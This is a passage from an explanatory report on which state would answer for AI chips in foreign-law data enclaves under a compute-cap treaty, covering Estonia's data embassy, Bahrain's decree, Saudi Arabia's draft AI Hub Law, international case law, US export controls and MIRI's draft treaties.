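# Which state answers for AI compute hosted in a foreign-jurisdiction zone under an international agreement

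## Compute enclaves and the agreements that would have to count them

A compute enclave is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, that is on one state's territory (the host) but governed by another state's law (the guest) under an agreement or statute. The operator, usually a company or a government agency, runs the machines and may come from the host state, the guest state or a third country. The best-known kind of enclave is the data embassy, in which a foreign state keeps its data and systems under its own law, usually with immunities like those of a diplomatic mission.

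The first data embassies held registers and backups, so there was little reason to count their processors. Gulf governments and companies now offer the same legal arrangement for AI data centres, where the number of processors matters. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would limit how much computing capacity ("compute") a state may hold or a developer may use. A limit on states only works if each chip counts towards some state's total. A chip in an enclave could be assigned to any of up to three states, and the enclave laws written so far deal with data and courts, not with which state's total should include the chip.

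### From Estonia's registers to Bahrain's cloud customers

After the cyberattacks of 2007, Estonia's government strengthened its defences, turned to tougher penalties for cybercrime and worked out a plan to keep Estonian data and systems outside the country, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. On 20 June 2017 the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg, Jüri Ratas and Xavier Bettel, signed the agreement that made this possible. The servers are in a data centre that Luxembourg's government owns. According to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, they hold the land, population and business registers and the State Gazette, among other systems, and the plan was for Estonia to have full control of them.

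The two governments made a separate treaty because they did not think existing diplomatic law was enough for the arrangement. In the preamble to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, they placed it "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty on embassies and their staff, but called the Convention "not sufficient" as a framework for hosting data and information systems. The treaty went to Luxembourg's parliament for approval in September 2017 with the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017). Monaco also has a digital embassy in Luxembourg, though the concept has yet to spread widely, as Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) notes.

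A year later, Bahrain took another route with *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018*, a domestic statute that requires no treaty and covers foreign companies as well as foreign governments. The Council of Ministers designates foreign states and Bahraini data centres by regulation. Once it has done so, the "customer content" of a client from a designated state comes under the exclusive jurisdiction of that state's courts and authorities, which can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve it. The provider must send Bahrain's Attorney General a copy of each order, and Bahraini authorities enforce final orders on request. If the Council later excludes a state or a data centre, the existing rules continue to apply for 120 days.

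Switzerland is one beneficiary: data in Bahrain's cloud centres can remain under Swiss law, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). The Forum contrasts Bahrain's "host-statute" model, which a government can put in place faster, with treaty-based premises on the Estonian pattern, which give stronger protection. (It also describes Bahrain's scheme as subject to case-by-case approvals from individual providers. That does not match the decree, which leaves designation to the Council of Ministers.)

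The decree's definition of customer content covers the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to the provider, and also "any computational results" that the customer derives from the service. So if a Swiss company trained an AI model in a designated Bahraini data centre, the model would, on a plain reading, be customer content and fall under Swiss jurisdiction. The processors that trained it would not, because they are the provider's equipment and nothing in the decree exempts them from Bahraini law. A compute cap would have to apply to these processors, which remain under Bahraini jurisdiction.

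### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law combines the treaty route and the statute route. The kingdom's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST, 2025) opened the draft to public consultation from 14 April to 14 May 2025 and presented it as a way to attract investment in data centres and AI. A summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), describes a "hub" as either a standalone data centre or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one. A hub could therefore be a few fenced-off rows in a hall that otherwise holds ordinary Saudi compute.

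The draft includes three types of hub. They differ as follows, according to summaries by Clyde & Co, CMS (*Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, 2025) and Al Tamimi & Company (*Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The guest government alone | The operator itself, or its subscribers | Customers of a cloud provider |
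| Operator | The guest state | An approved third-party company | A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Governing law | The guest state's | The guest state's | For customer content, that of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| Agreement needed | A bilateral agreement between Saudi Arabia and the guest state | A bilateral agreement with the guest state and an agreement with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state; no bilateral agreement necessarily |
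| Wind-down after termination | As the bilateral agreement provides | As the bilateral agreement provides | 120 days |

The private hub uses the Estonian model, with Saudi Arabia as the host. The guest state runs the hub, and Saudi Arabia protects it and supplies the resources it needs.

A virtual hub is closer to Bahrain's scheme. Foreign law governs each customer's content, so one data hall could hold content under several foreign laws while a single Saudi company runs every machine in it. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a clause under which Saudi authorities may still act where they reasonably consider that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". The phrase "or any other state" extends the clause beyond Saudi Arabia's own security. Read broadly, it would allow,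 but not require, the host to intervene against misuse of AI that harms others.

The extended hub is the type most likely to interest a large AI company, and the published summaries disagree most about it. Clyde & Co write that the guest country's laws govern the operator's services. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reports, in *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, that the operator runs the hub in compliance with Saudi law while the guest country oversees its own legal framework for the hosted data. Al Tamimi & Company's reading, that operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless they have a specific exemption, may reconcile the two. On that reading, a company that imports chips through a Saudi port or signs a power contract in Riyadh does so under Saudi law, even if the guest country's law governs the chips once they are inside the hub.

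The law firms agree more closely on who is responsible for the operator's compliance. Al Tamimi & Company write that the operator bears full responsibility for managing the hub and that the guest country must ensure its compliance. Pinsent Masons put the guest country's duty more strongly, saying its government would have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and with international best practice on data protection, cybersecurity and data-centre services. CMS finds it unclear from the wording whether an extended hub also has the immunities of a private one.

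It is also somewhat unclear who would use an extended hub. *KSA* (O'Connell 2025), a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the hub as hosting data *for* the guest country under an outside manager, which sounds like a government outsourcing its servers. Clyde & Co and CMS both describe a hub that serves the operator. If they are right, a commercial AI developer could train its own models there under the law of a friendly state, and the guest government would not have to run or use any of the machines.

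Under the draft, the Council of Ministers or its delegate may unilaterally terminate any agreement, or cancel any approval, to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if Saudi Arabia no longer has diplomatic relations with the guest country. O'Connell adds the same ground for the foreign state whose law governs a virtual hub. The sources differ on how long the law's provisions would continue after termination. Pinsent Masons report 120 days for every type of hub, or longer if the termination notice says so. Al Tamimi & Company apply the 120 days only to virtual hubs and leave the other two types to their bilateral agreements. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* also reports that the period depends on the type of hub, so Al Tamimi's reading looks safer.

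According to Pinsent Masons, the wind-down is meant to let users move data and services to another provider. Chips are harder to move because they are heavy, expensive and often under export licence. They may well still be in the data hall when the guest's law lapses and only the host's law applies. A treaty that had counted them as the guest's would need a rule for this case.

None of this is known to be in force yet. In January 2026 Semafor described the law as not yet enacted, and in May the World Economic Forum still called it a draft. The CMS country guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* also lists it as a draft and adds that, despite its title, it does not regulate AI systems. No approval by the Council of Ministers is publicly known as of 7 October 2026, but the latest dated confirmation that the law was still a draft is five months old.

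In January 2026 Semafor reported that G42, the Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, was trying to persuade foreign governments to house their data in "digital embassies" on its infrastructure. G42 argues that the data would be safer from natural disasters and cybercrime, and that hosting would cost less. Land and energy are cheaper in the Gulf than in many of the countries it is courting. G42 can provide the building and the software, but it cannot exempt them from Emirati law on its own. A guest government that wanted more than a contractual promise would still need a statute or a treaty from the United Arab Emirates.

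### What a cap would measure

Developers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers as computers store them. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the common yardstick is the Nvidia H100, an AI processor that performs about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. Nvidia's headline figure is about twice that because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, so a treaty would have to specify which figure applies. One H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, so a newer processor that runs three times as fast counts as three.

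For a group of $N$ H100-equivalents that runs for $t$ seconds, the total computation is

$$C = N \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times u \times t$$

where $u$ is the share of the theoretical speed that the machines reach in practice. Take 100,000 H100-equivalents and assume that $u$ is 0.4, a plausible figure for a large training run. The group then performs about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a day. It passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in about three days. It reaches $10^{26}$ in a month.

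An agreement could cap either side of that equation. A cap on capacity would limit $N$, the hardware a state may hold, and the parties would need to know which state each chip belongs to, whether or not anyone is using it. A cap on training runs would limit $C$. Under that cap, the location of the chips matters less than who starts the job and who can see that it is running, and a developer could try to stay under the limit by splitting one run between sites in different countries.

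Either kind of cap would be hard to trust without the checks a verification treaty would supply. Each state would submit a declaration, a formal report of what compute it has and where, to an international verification body. That body would compare the declarations with other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. It would also send inspectors to the sites and report any mismatch to the other parties. Several groups have drafted treaties of this kind, but none binds any state.

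No treaty known to be in force in October 2026 caps compute or gives international inspectors a right to enter data centres to count it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on chips or training runs. The EU's AI Act uses a FLOP threshold to trigger duties for companies that provide models, but doesn't limit how much compute a state may hold. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, and the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 are voluntary, and neither contains a compute cap. How a cap would treat an enclave therefore depends on treaties that states might write in the future.

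### One hub and three states

Suppose a company from state O runs an extended hub of 100,000 H100-equivalents in state H, under the law of state G. This hypothetical hub fits the Saudi draft as the law firms describe it. An extended hub is the best test because the operator's state, the host state and the guest state can all be different, whereas in a private hub the guest state is also the operator, and in a virtual hub the operator is a company of the host state.

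A hub of this size is plausible. It would draw around 140 megawatts, allowing about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 for the chip, its share of the server and network, and cooling. In September 2026 the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, said that the kingdom was working with the private sector to develop more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity (Arab News, 2026). That would be enough for a hundred such hubs, or more with newer chips that do more work per watt. He did not tie the plan to the hub law, and most of the capacity may never be in an enclave.

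Suppose H, G and O all join a treaty that caps each state at one million H100-equivalents. One of them has to declare the hub. H knows that the hub exists because, under the Saudi draft as O'Connell describes it, a "Competent Authority" in the host state would keep a register of all hubs, the corresponding foreign states and the agreements. But that register would list hubs, not chips, and it is the operator that has an exact inventory. The state that declares the hub also need not be the one whose total includes the chips. If H already holds 950,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere, adding the hub to its total puts H in breach of the cap, while adding it to G's or O's may put no state in breach.

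The state that reports the compute may be unable to give inspectors access to it. H issues the visas and controls the road to the site. G may also have a say over entry if its agreement with H makes the hub inviolable, which means that H's officials cannot enter or search it without G's consent. The company from O holds the keys and passwords, and without its cooperation an inspector who gets into the hall will see little more than racks of machines.

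If the company trains a model well beyond what the treaty allows, it is unclear which state should answer for the breach. On Pinsent Masons' account, G has guaranteed the operator's conduct, but only to H, in a bilateral agreement that does not include the other parties to the treaty. The guarantee would cover the breach only if the treaty's limit had become one of the "relevant laws" that the operator must obey, which depends on what G has enacted. H let the hub in and could have closed it. O signed neither of the agreements that set up the hub, but the company is incorporated under O's law, probably has its headquarters and senior engineers there, and may fear O's regulators more than it fears anyone in H or G.

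## Territory, jurisdiction, control and ownership as grounds of attribution

The host state, the guest state and the operator's home state each have a different tie to the hypothetical hub, so each could claim or disclaim it. Four kinds of tie could serve as grounds of attribution: territory, jurisdiction, control and ownership.

Territory, the simplest ground, assigns a chip to the state where it is located. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to regulate under international law. Control is a question of fact. A state controls a group of machines if its officials, or a company that will in practice obey them, can decide which jobs the machines run and can stop them. Ownership is legal title to the chips. Since the owner is usually a company, attributing chips to a state by ownership usually requires determining the company's nationality.

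If a Saudi company owns and runs a data centre in Riyadh under Saudi law, territory, jurisdiction, control and ownership all point to Saudi Arabia, and a treaty could use any of them. But one ground can easily be present without the others. A finance firm that buys chips and leases them out owns machines it may never see, and an intruder who steals the administrators' passwords controls the machines without any right to do so.

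### Jurisdiction is three powers

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into the power to make law, the power to judge, and the power to enforce law through arrests, searches, seizures and closures. A state can fairly easily make laws about conduct abroad and judge that conduct in its own courts. France can make it a crime for a French citizen to kill someone in Brazil, and a French court can try him when he comes home. But French police cannot arrest him in Brazil unless Brazil agrees.

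The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, made this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Turkey had prosecuted a French ship's officer after a fatal collision on the high seas, and the Court found no rule against the prosecution. The Court said that states had wide freedom to apply their laws and courts to events abroad, but could not exercise power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. Many lawyers now think the first part of that ruling is too generous, but the second part still stands.

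A host's consent is one such permission, and the host can give it for some powers and not others. For virtual hubs, the Saudi draft would let a foreign state apply its law and decide cases about customer content, but would leave enforcement at the data centre to Saudi officials. Pinsent Masons quote a clause that gives the designated foreign state's courts and authorities "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" for that content. Those courts could issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve it, according to O'Connell, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, though they could intervene if the kingdom's vital interests were under threat.

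Saudi Arabia would keep its jurisdiction under this arrangement. Foreign law would apply in the hub because a Saudi statute gave it effect, and the Council of Ministers could withdraw the approval. The clause also covers only customer content, so the processors would stay under Saudi law, just as processors in Bahrain stay under Bahraini law. If a compute treaty assigned chips to "the state with jurisdiction" without specifying which power that meant, two states could each plausibly argue that the other should declare the same data hall.

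The words "responsibility and liability" concern content, so they don't settle who answers for misuse, and a Saudi statute cannot bind the other parties to a treaty. A provision on private hubs comes closer because, according to Reed Smith, it makes the guest country responsible for ensuring compliance with all relevant international legal requirements. If a compute cap were one of those requirements, the host could cite this provision when another party complained, but like the guarantee for extended hubs, it would bind only the host and the guest.

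### Why an embassy is not foreign soil

Even a real embassy is part of the host state's territory, so calling a hub a "data embassy" would not make it the guest's. The host keeps sovereignty over the land but limits what its own officials may do there. Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's agents may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, and the premises are immune from search and seizure. Article 41 requires diplomats to respect the host's laws.

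In *Radwan v Radwan* (1972), an English court had to decide whether the Egyptian consulate general in London was outside the British Isles. A husband had pronounced a divorce there, which could count as a foreign divorce only if the consulate lay outside them. The judge held that it lay inside. Julian Assange's stay in Ecuador's London embassy is a better-known example. He entered in June 2012 in breach of his bail, and English law applied to him the whole time, but the police could not arrest him there until Ecuador let them in almost seven years later. A London court then sentenced him for the bail offence.

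A state that hosts an embassy keeps the power to make law there and, subject to the diplomats' personal immunities, the power to judge. It mostly gives up enforcement inside the building. In a Saudi virtual hub, the host state would keep enforcement over customer content but give up the power to make law and to judge.

The guest country's law would govern a private hub, and Saudi authorities could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell. This is closer to the rule for consulates, which lets the host state assume consent to enter in a fire, than to the rule for embassies, which has no such exception. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* describes the privileges of private hubs as "diplomatic-like" and those of extended hubs as "limited".

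None of these arrangements changes which state's territory a hub is in. If a treaty capped chips by territory, the host would have to count the chips in every hub on its soil, however strong the hub's immunities, unless the treaty made an exception.

### "Jurisdiction or control" in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, covers weapons that a state keeps outside its borders. Each party must destroy the chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" and also those "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". Any one of these grounds is enough, so two states can both have a duty to destroy the same stockpile.

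The Convention does not define jurisdiction or control, but Article VII treats them differently. A party must pass laws prohibiting banned activities by people and companies on its territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction "as recognized by international law". It must also not permit those activities in any place under its control, which requires the practical power to stop them as well as a law. A party must extend its criminal law to its nationals wherever they are, but this duty covers only "natural persons" (human beings). If a compute treaty copied that wording, the operator's home state would have to legislate for its citizens who work in a hub abroad but not for the company that employs them.

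Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a situation much like an enclave. A party must report any chemical weapons on its territory that another state owns and possesses, if they are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control, but it does not have to supply a detailed inventory of them. The drafters most likely had foreign military bases in mind, and no treaty body or court is known to have applied the clause to a data centre. Applied to compute, the rule would require the host state to report that a private hub exists and the guest state to list the chips.

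The clause would not apply to an extended hub, because it covers only what another *state* owns and possesses, and a company would own the machines there. The host would therefore have to follow the general rule and supply the inventory for any place under its jurisdiction. The guest could owe the same inventory for the same reason.

A "jurisdiction or control" test can make two states responsible for the same item. This does little harm with chemical weapons, because a shell is more likely to be destroyed if two states both have a duty to destroy it. But if two states both have to count the same chip toward a cap, the total is wrong. The test works well for a ban or a duty to report, but a cap needs a further rule that assigns each chip to one state.

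### How courts have read control abroad

The fullest case law on control outside a state's territory comes from human rights courts. In *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered the deaths of six Iraqis in and around Basra in 2003, when Britain was an occupying power. The European Convention on Human Rights protects people "within" a state's jurisdiction, so the judges had to decide whether Britain had jurisdiction in Basra. They used control to establish jurisdiction, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lists jurisdiction and control as alternatives. A compute treaty would have to specify which usage it followed.

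The Court treated jurisdiction as mainly territorial, with exceptions. A state has jurisdiction abroad if it has effective control of an area, usually through its armed forces. It also has jurisdiction over people under the authority and control of its agents, which can arise when the state exercises public powers abroad with the local government's consent. Britain had taken over responsibility for security in south-east Iraq, and its soldiers were carrying out security operations there, so the people who died had been within its jurisdiction. Britain therefore had a duty to investigate the deaths properly, which the Court found it had failed to do in five of the six cases.

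The passage on consent is the most relevant to enclaves. A guest state that ran a private hub with its own officials, under its own law and at the host's invitation, would be exercising powers that normally belong to the host. An extended hub is a weaker case, because the people on site would work for a company and the guest might have no official in the country. (Whether a company's acts can count as a state's own is a separate question, which belongs to the law on breach.)

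*Al-Skeini* also shows the limits of the comparison. The judges explained that earlier custody cases had depended on physical power over a person, not just on control of the building, ship or aircraft holding them. Nobody has worked out an equivalent for processors. The definition at the start of this section, the ability to choose which jobs run and to stop them, also emphasizes physical power, but over machines rather than people.

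Even under that definition, the host has some control. It can stop every job in the hall by cutting the electricity, but unlike the operator, it cannot see the jobs or choose between them.

### A company's nationality

The leading case on corporate nationality is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company supplied electricity in Catalonia but was incorporated in Canada and had its registered office in Toronto. Belgium maintained that Belgians held most of its shares. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders. The Court dismissed the claim because the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose laws it is incorporated and where it has its registered office, which in this case was Canada.

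The judgment was about which state may bring a claim when somebody harms a company. It did not make the state of incorporation answerable for everything its companies do abroad. The rule also depends on legal form rather than substance, and in 2006 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, proposed an exception for shell companies. Under that exception, a company has the nationality of another state if foreigners control it, it does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in that other state.

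The US government applies a different test to AI chips, based on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Under this test, a Chinese technology group incorporated in the Cayman Islands and run from Beijing would be linked to China, whereas the *Barcelona Traction* rule would link it to the Cayman Islands, and so to the United Kingdom, which is responsible for the islands' foreign relations.

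Territorial and ownership rules can produce very different national totals for the same shipment of chips. In November 2026 the US approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, according to Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. Up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies own, and the rest are for QAI, a Qatari state company. A territorial rule would assign all 300,000 to Qatar, while an ownership rule could assign up to 200,000 to the US if the data centres' owners also own the chips and hold them through companies that count as American.

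Owners can also change nationality. A US rule of July 2026 let G42 and its affiliate Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence, but the approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts. The two firms must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If they became American, a cap based on ownership would count all their chips, even those still in the same place, toward the American total instead of the Emirati one.

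### The exporter as a fourth state

The US can influence a hub even when it is not the host, the guest or the operator's home state, because it licenses exports of advanced AI chips. It attaches conditions to those licenses and can refuse further shipments.

Wilkins reports that in 2025 the United States allowed Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 chips each, after years of blocking large sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China. The approved buyers were Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, and G42. The Commerce Department set the limit in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s at 16-bit precision. Each approval therefore came to a little under 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than the hypothetical hub. Saudi plans are much larger. *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi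 AI hope*, published by Computer Weekly, reports that Nvidia's first deal with the kingdom, for 18,000 chips, was the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years.

US terms for exporting advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia have since diverged. Since 10 July 2026, UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies with their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) have not needed a licence for these chips in the UAE, and the rule sets no maximum quantity for them. Everyone else there still needs a licence, including Emirati state-owned companies that are not on the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that a later US rule kept that requirement. Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group of countries that the UAE joined (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military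 equipment*, 2026), and buyers there still need licences.

The July US rule depends on where chips are going and who will receive them, not on whose law governs the data hall. American rules therefore give little support to the expectation among analysts and industry insiders, reported by Computer Weekly in May 2025, that the Saudi hub law would help the kingdom obtain restricted chips. Computer Weekly also reported that the UAE had made data-embassy agreements with France and Italy. If France wanted to install its own advanced Nvidia chips in a data embassy in Abu Dhabi, it would need a US licence, because the embassy counts as being in the UAE for export purposes and the French government is not on the approved list. It would not normally need a licence to install the same chips in Paris.

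American conditions can also follow chips after delivery. In November 2026 the US introduced a worldwide control with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is aimed at companies that rent computing power abroad because they cannot buy the chips. A licence is necessary if a data centre, or several linked ones, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The unit multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100 that is

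$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. TechCrunch's figure, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays, is about 750. The operator of the hypothetical hub would cross it by renting less than one per cent of its capacity to a Chinese company.

Chips already in place can come under the control if their use changes, and the owner or operator must then get US authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that already served such customers had 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

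This arguably amounts to control, because chips go out of date within a few years and an operator that loses access to new ones falls behind. Courts have also given weight to dependence. In *Catan v Moldova and Russia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the treatment of schools in Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova, although there was no evidence that Russian agents had taken part. The Court took the region's dependence on Russian military, economic and political support as a strong indication that Russia had effective control.

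But Russia also had soldiers and a large arms depot in the region, and the local administration owed its survival to Moscow. The US has an export-control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities. If an operator defied Washington, its installed chips would keep running. The penalty that Morrison Foerster quote concerns future exports. The US could add fines or sanctions, but none of these measures would let an American official choose the next training job or stop the current one.

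Supply power is better understood as leverage combined with a claim of jurisdiction. The US makes rules for chips abroad and enforces them mainly by withholding further supplies from buyers. If a treaty treated that as control, the US would have to count most of the world's advanced AI chips as its own, because most of them depend on American technology. It would then exceed any plausible cap on the day the treaty took effect. The answer would change if licences required a lock that US officials could operate remotely, because they could then stop the machines, although they still couldn't choose what the machines run.

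### The three hubs under each ground

The table applies each ground to the three Saudi hub types. As in the earlier hypothetical, H is the host state, G is the guest state and O is the operator's home state. C is the state of a virtual hub's customer. The table assumes that whoever runs the machines also owns them.

| Ground | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | H | H | H |
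| Power to make law | G | G for the operator's services; H outside the hub | C for content; H for the machines |
| Power to judge | G | Probably G, depending on the bilateral agreement | C for content; H for the machines |
| Power to enforce on site | G, except in emergencies | Unclear: H, unless the hub has immunity | H |
| Control | G | O, if the company obeys it; otherwise no state clearly | H, if the provider obeys it |
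| Ownership | G | O | H by incorporation; possibly another state by ultimate parent |
| Do the grounds agree? | No: H or G | No: H, G or O | On the machines, usually (H); on content, no (H or C) |

The US appears in the table only if it is G, O or C, because its licences give it leverage over all three types but do not make it any of those states.

Territory is the only ground that gives the same answer for every hub, and anyone with a map can check it. But it can put the duty to count on a state that cannot see what the machines are doing. Control would put the duty on whoever can see, but in an extended hub it requires guessing which government the company would obey if two gave it opposite orders.

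Attribution is probably easy for a virtual hub with thousands of small customers, but it is harder when one customer rents most of the data hall and brings its own engineers. In October 2026 Humain announced 84 megawatts of new capacity, 50 of them for a single unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nothing suggests that this site will be a hub under the draft law, but in a virtual hub on the same commercial terms, the chips would be Saudi by territory and, if Humain owned them, by ownership. If the customer's engineers held the passwords and chose the jobs, an American company would have day-to-day control.

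## What drafted AI agreements say about compute on another state's soil

The fullest draft treaties on AI attribute chips to states mainly by jurisdiction, but they do not specify whether that means the power to make laws, to judge cases or to enforce the law. Two of them come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. Its staff argue that superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), keeps most of the first draft's wording.

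Neither draft is a government proposal. The web version describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration, so they may have left its ambiguities for negotiators to resolve. Neither draft mentions data embassies or AI hubs, so any application to them is an inference from the wording.

### What the drafts limit

Both drafts ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They also ban "post-training" above $10^{23}$ FLOP, a term that covers further training of a finished model and any training of a model that predates the treaty. States must report runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP before they start but need not report smaller ones.

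These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times the maximum, by Scher and colleagues' figures. They also calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the hypothetical hub, could reach the reporting threshold in about 100 seconds and the ban in under three hours. (They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit, and machines that reach half their theoretical speed.)

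To enforce such limits, the drafts would put almost every AI chip under monitoring. The rules would apply to each "covered chip cluster", defined as any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work on a job together. One example in the drafts is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips, so a data embassy that installed one to run AI on its registers would come under the treaty.

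Neither draft caps the total compute a state may hold. The later one would let its governing council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, but a national ceiling like the one in the earlier hypothetical would have to be added. Under both drafts, the state to which a hub is attributed declares it, reports its training runs and lets inspectors in.

### Who declares the hub

The clauses on these duties differ in how they identify the responsible state. The table applies them to the hypothetical extended hub, where H is the host state, G is the guest state and O is the operator's home state.

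| Duty or rule in both drafts | Words that pick out the state | State in the extended hub |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clusters in declared, monitored facilities | "within their jurisdiction" | G by governing law, H by territory |
| Report a training run | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | H, G and arguably O |
| Halt a run above the limit | The party that "discovers" it | Whichever finds out |
| Grant access for a challenge inspection | "the nation in which the site is present" | H |
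| Approve the inspection team | "the Party being inspected" | Unclear |
| Yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections | "in a given Party's territory" | H |
| Remove or disable clusters on leaving the treaty | "from its territory" | H |

Article V contains the main declaration duty. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must gather the clusters in its jurisdiction into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it must update at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Since G and H both have some form of jurisdiction over the extended hub, each could tell the verification body that the other was responsible for declaring it.

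The drafters probably did not consider this case. In an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues describe a state's task as locating all clusters "within its borders", as if borders and jurisdiction were the same. If they are, H must declare the hub. But Article I of both drafts refers to parties' "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests the two can differ, and G's lawyers could cite that wording.

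If H and G both declared the hub, it would do little harm, because there is no national total to distort and the serial numbers would reveal the overlap. If neither did, a shipment of new chips to the hub would still show up as missing, because under the drafts inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared cluster. Chips already in place when the treaty starts would not be tracked this way. Each state would have to find them through sales records, interviews, inspections and police work, but H's officials may have agreed not to enter the hub.

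The definition of a cluster also works poorly for a hub that occupies only part of a data hall. Both drafts give three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a cluster. A few fenced-off rows under G's law and the ordinary rows beside them could therefore form a single cluster governed by two legal systems. H and G would each need the other's inventory to describe it fully.

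A change of legal status is easier to handle. When a hub agreement ends and only the host's law remains, no chips move, so the requirement to give at least 14 days' notice before transferring chips would not apply. The next update of the register, at most 90 days later, should record the change.

The drafts' consolidation requirement could be a bigger obstacle to small data embassies. If the verification body asks, parties must move their chips into a smaller number of monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues do not regard this as a heavy burden, since owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. But if a guest government set up an embassy to keep its machines under its own law, moving them into someone else's facility would defeat that purpose.

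### Who reports a training run and who stops it

Article IV attributes a training run to a party based on who carries it out. A party must report its own runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction". The operator of the extended hub could be within the jurisdiction of H, where it works, G, whose law it follows, and O, where it is incorporated. The report must include the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to the data. The operator probably has the code, the estimate and the data, but H, G and O may have none of them.

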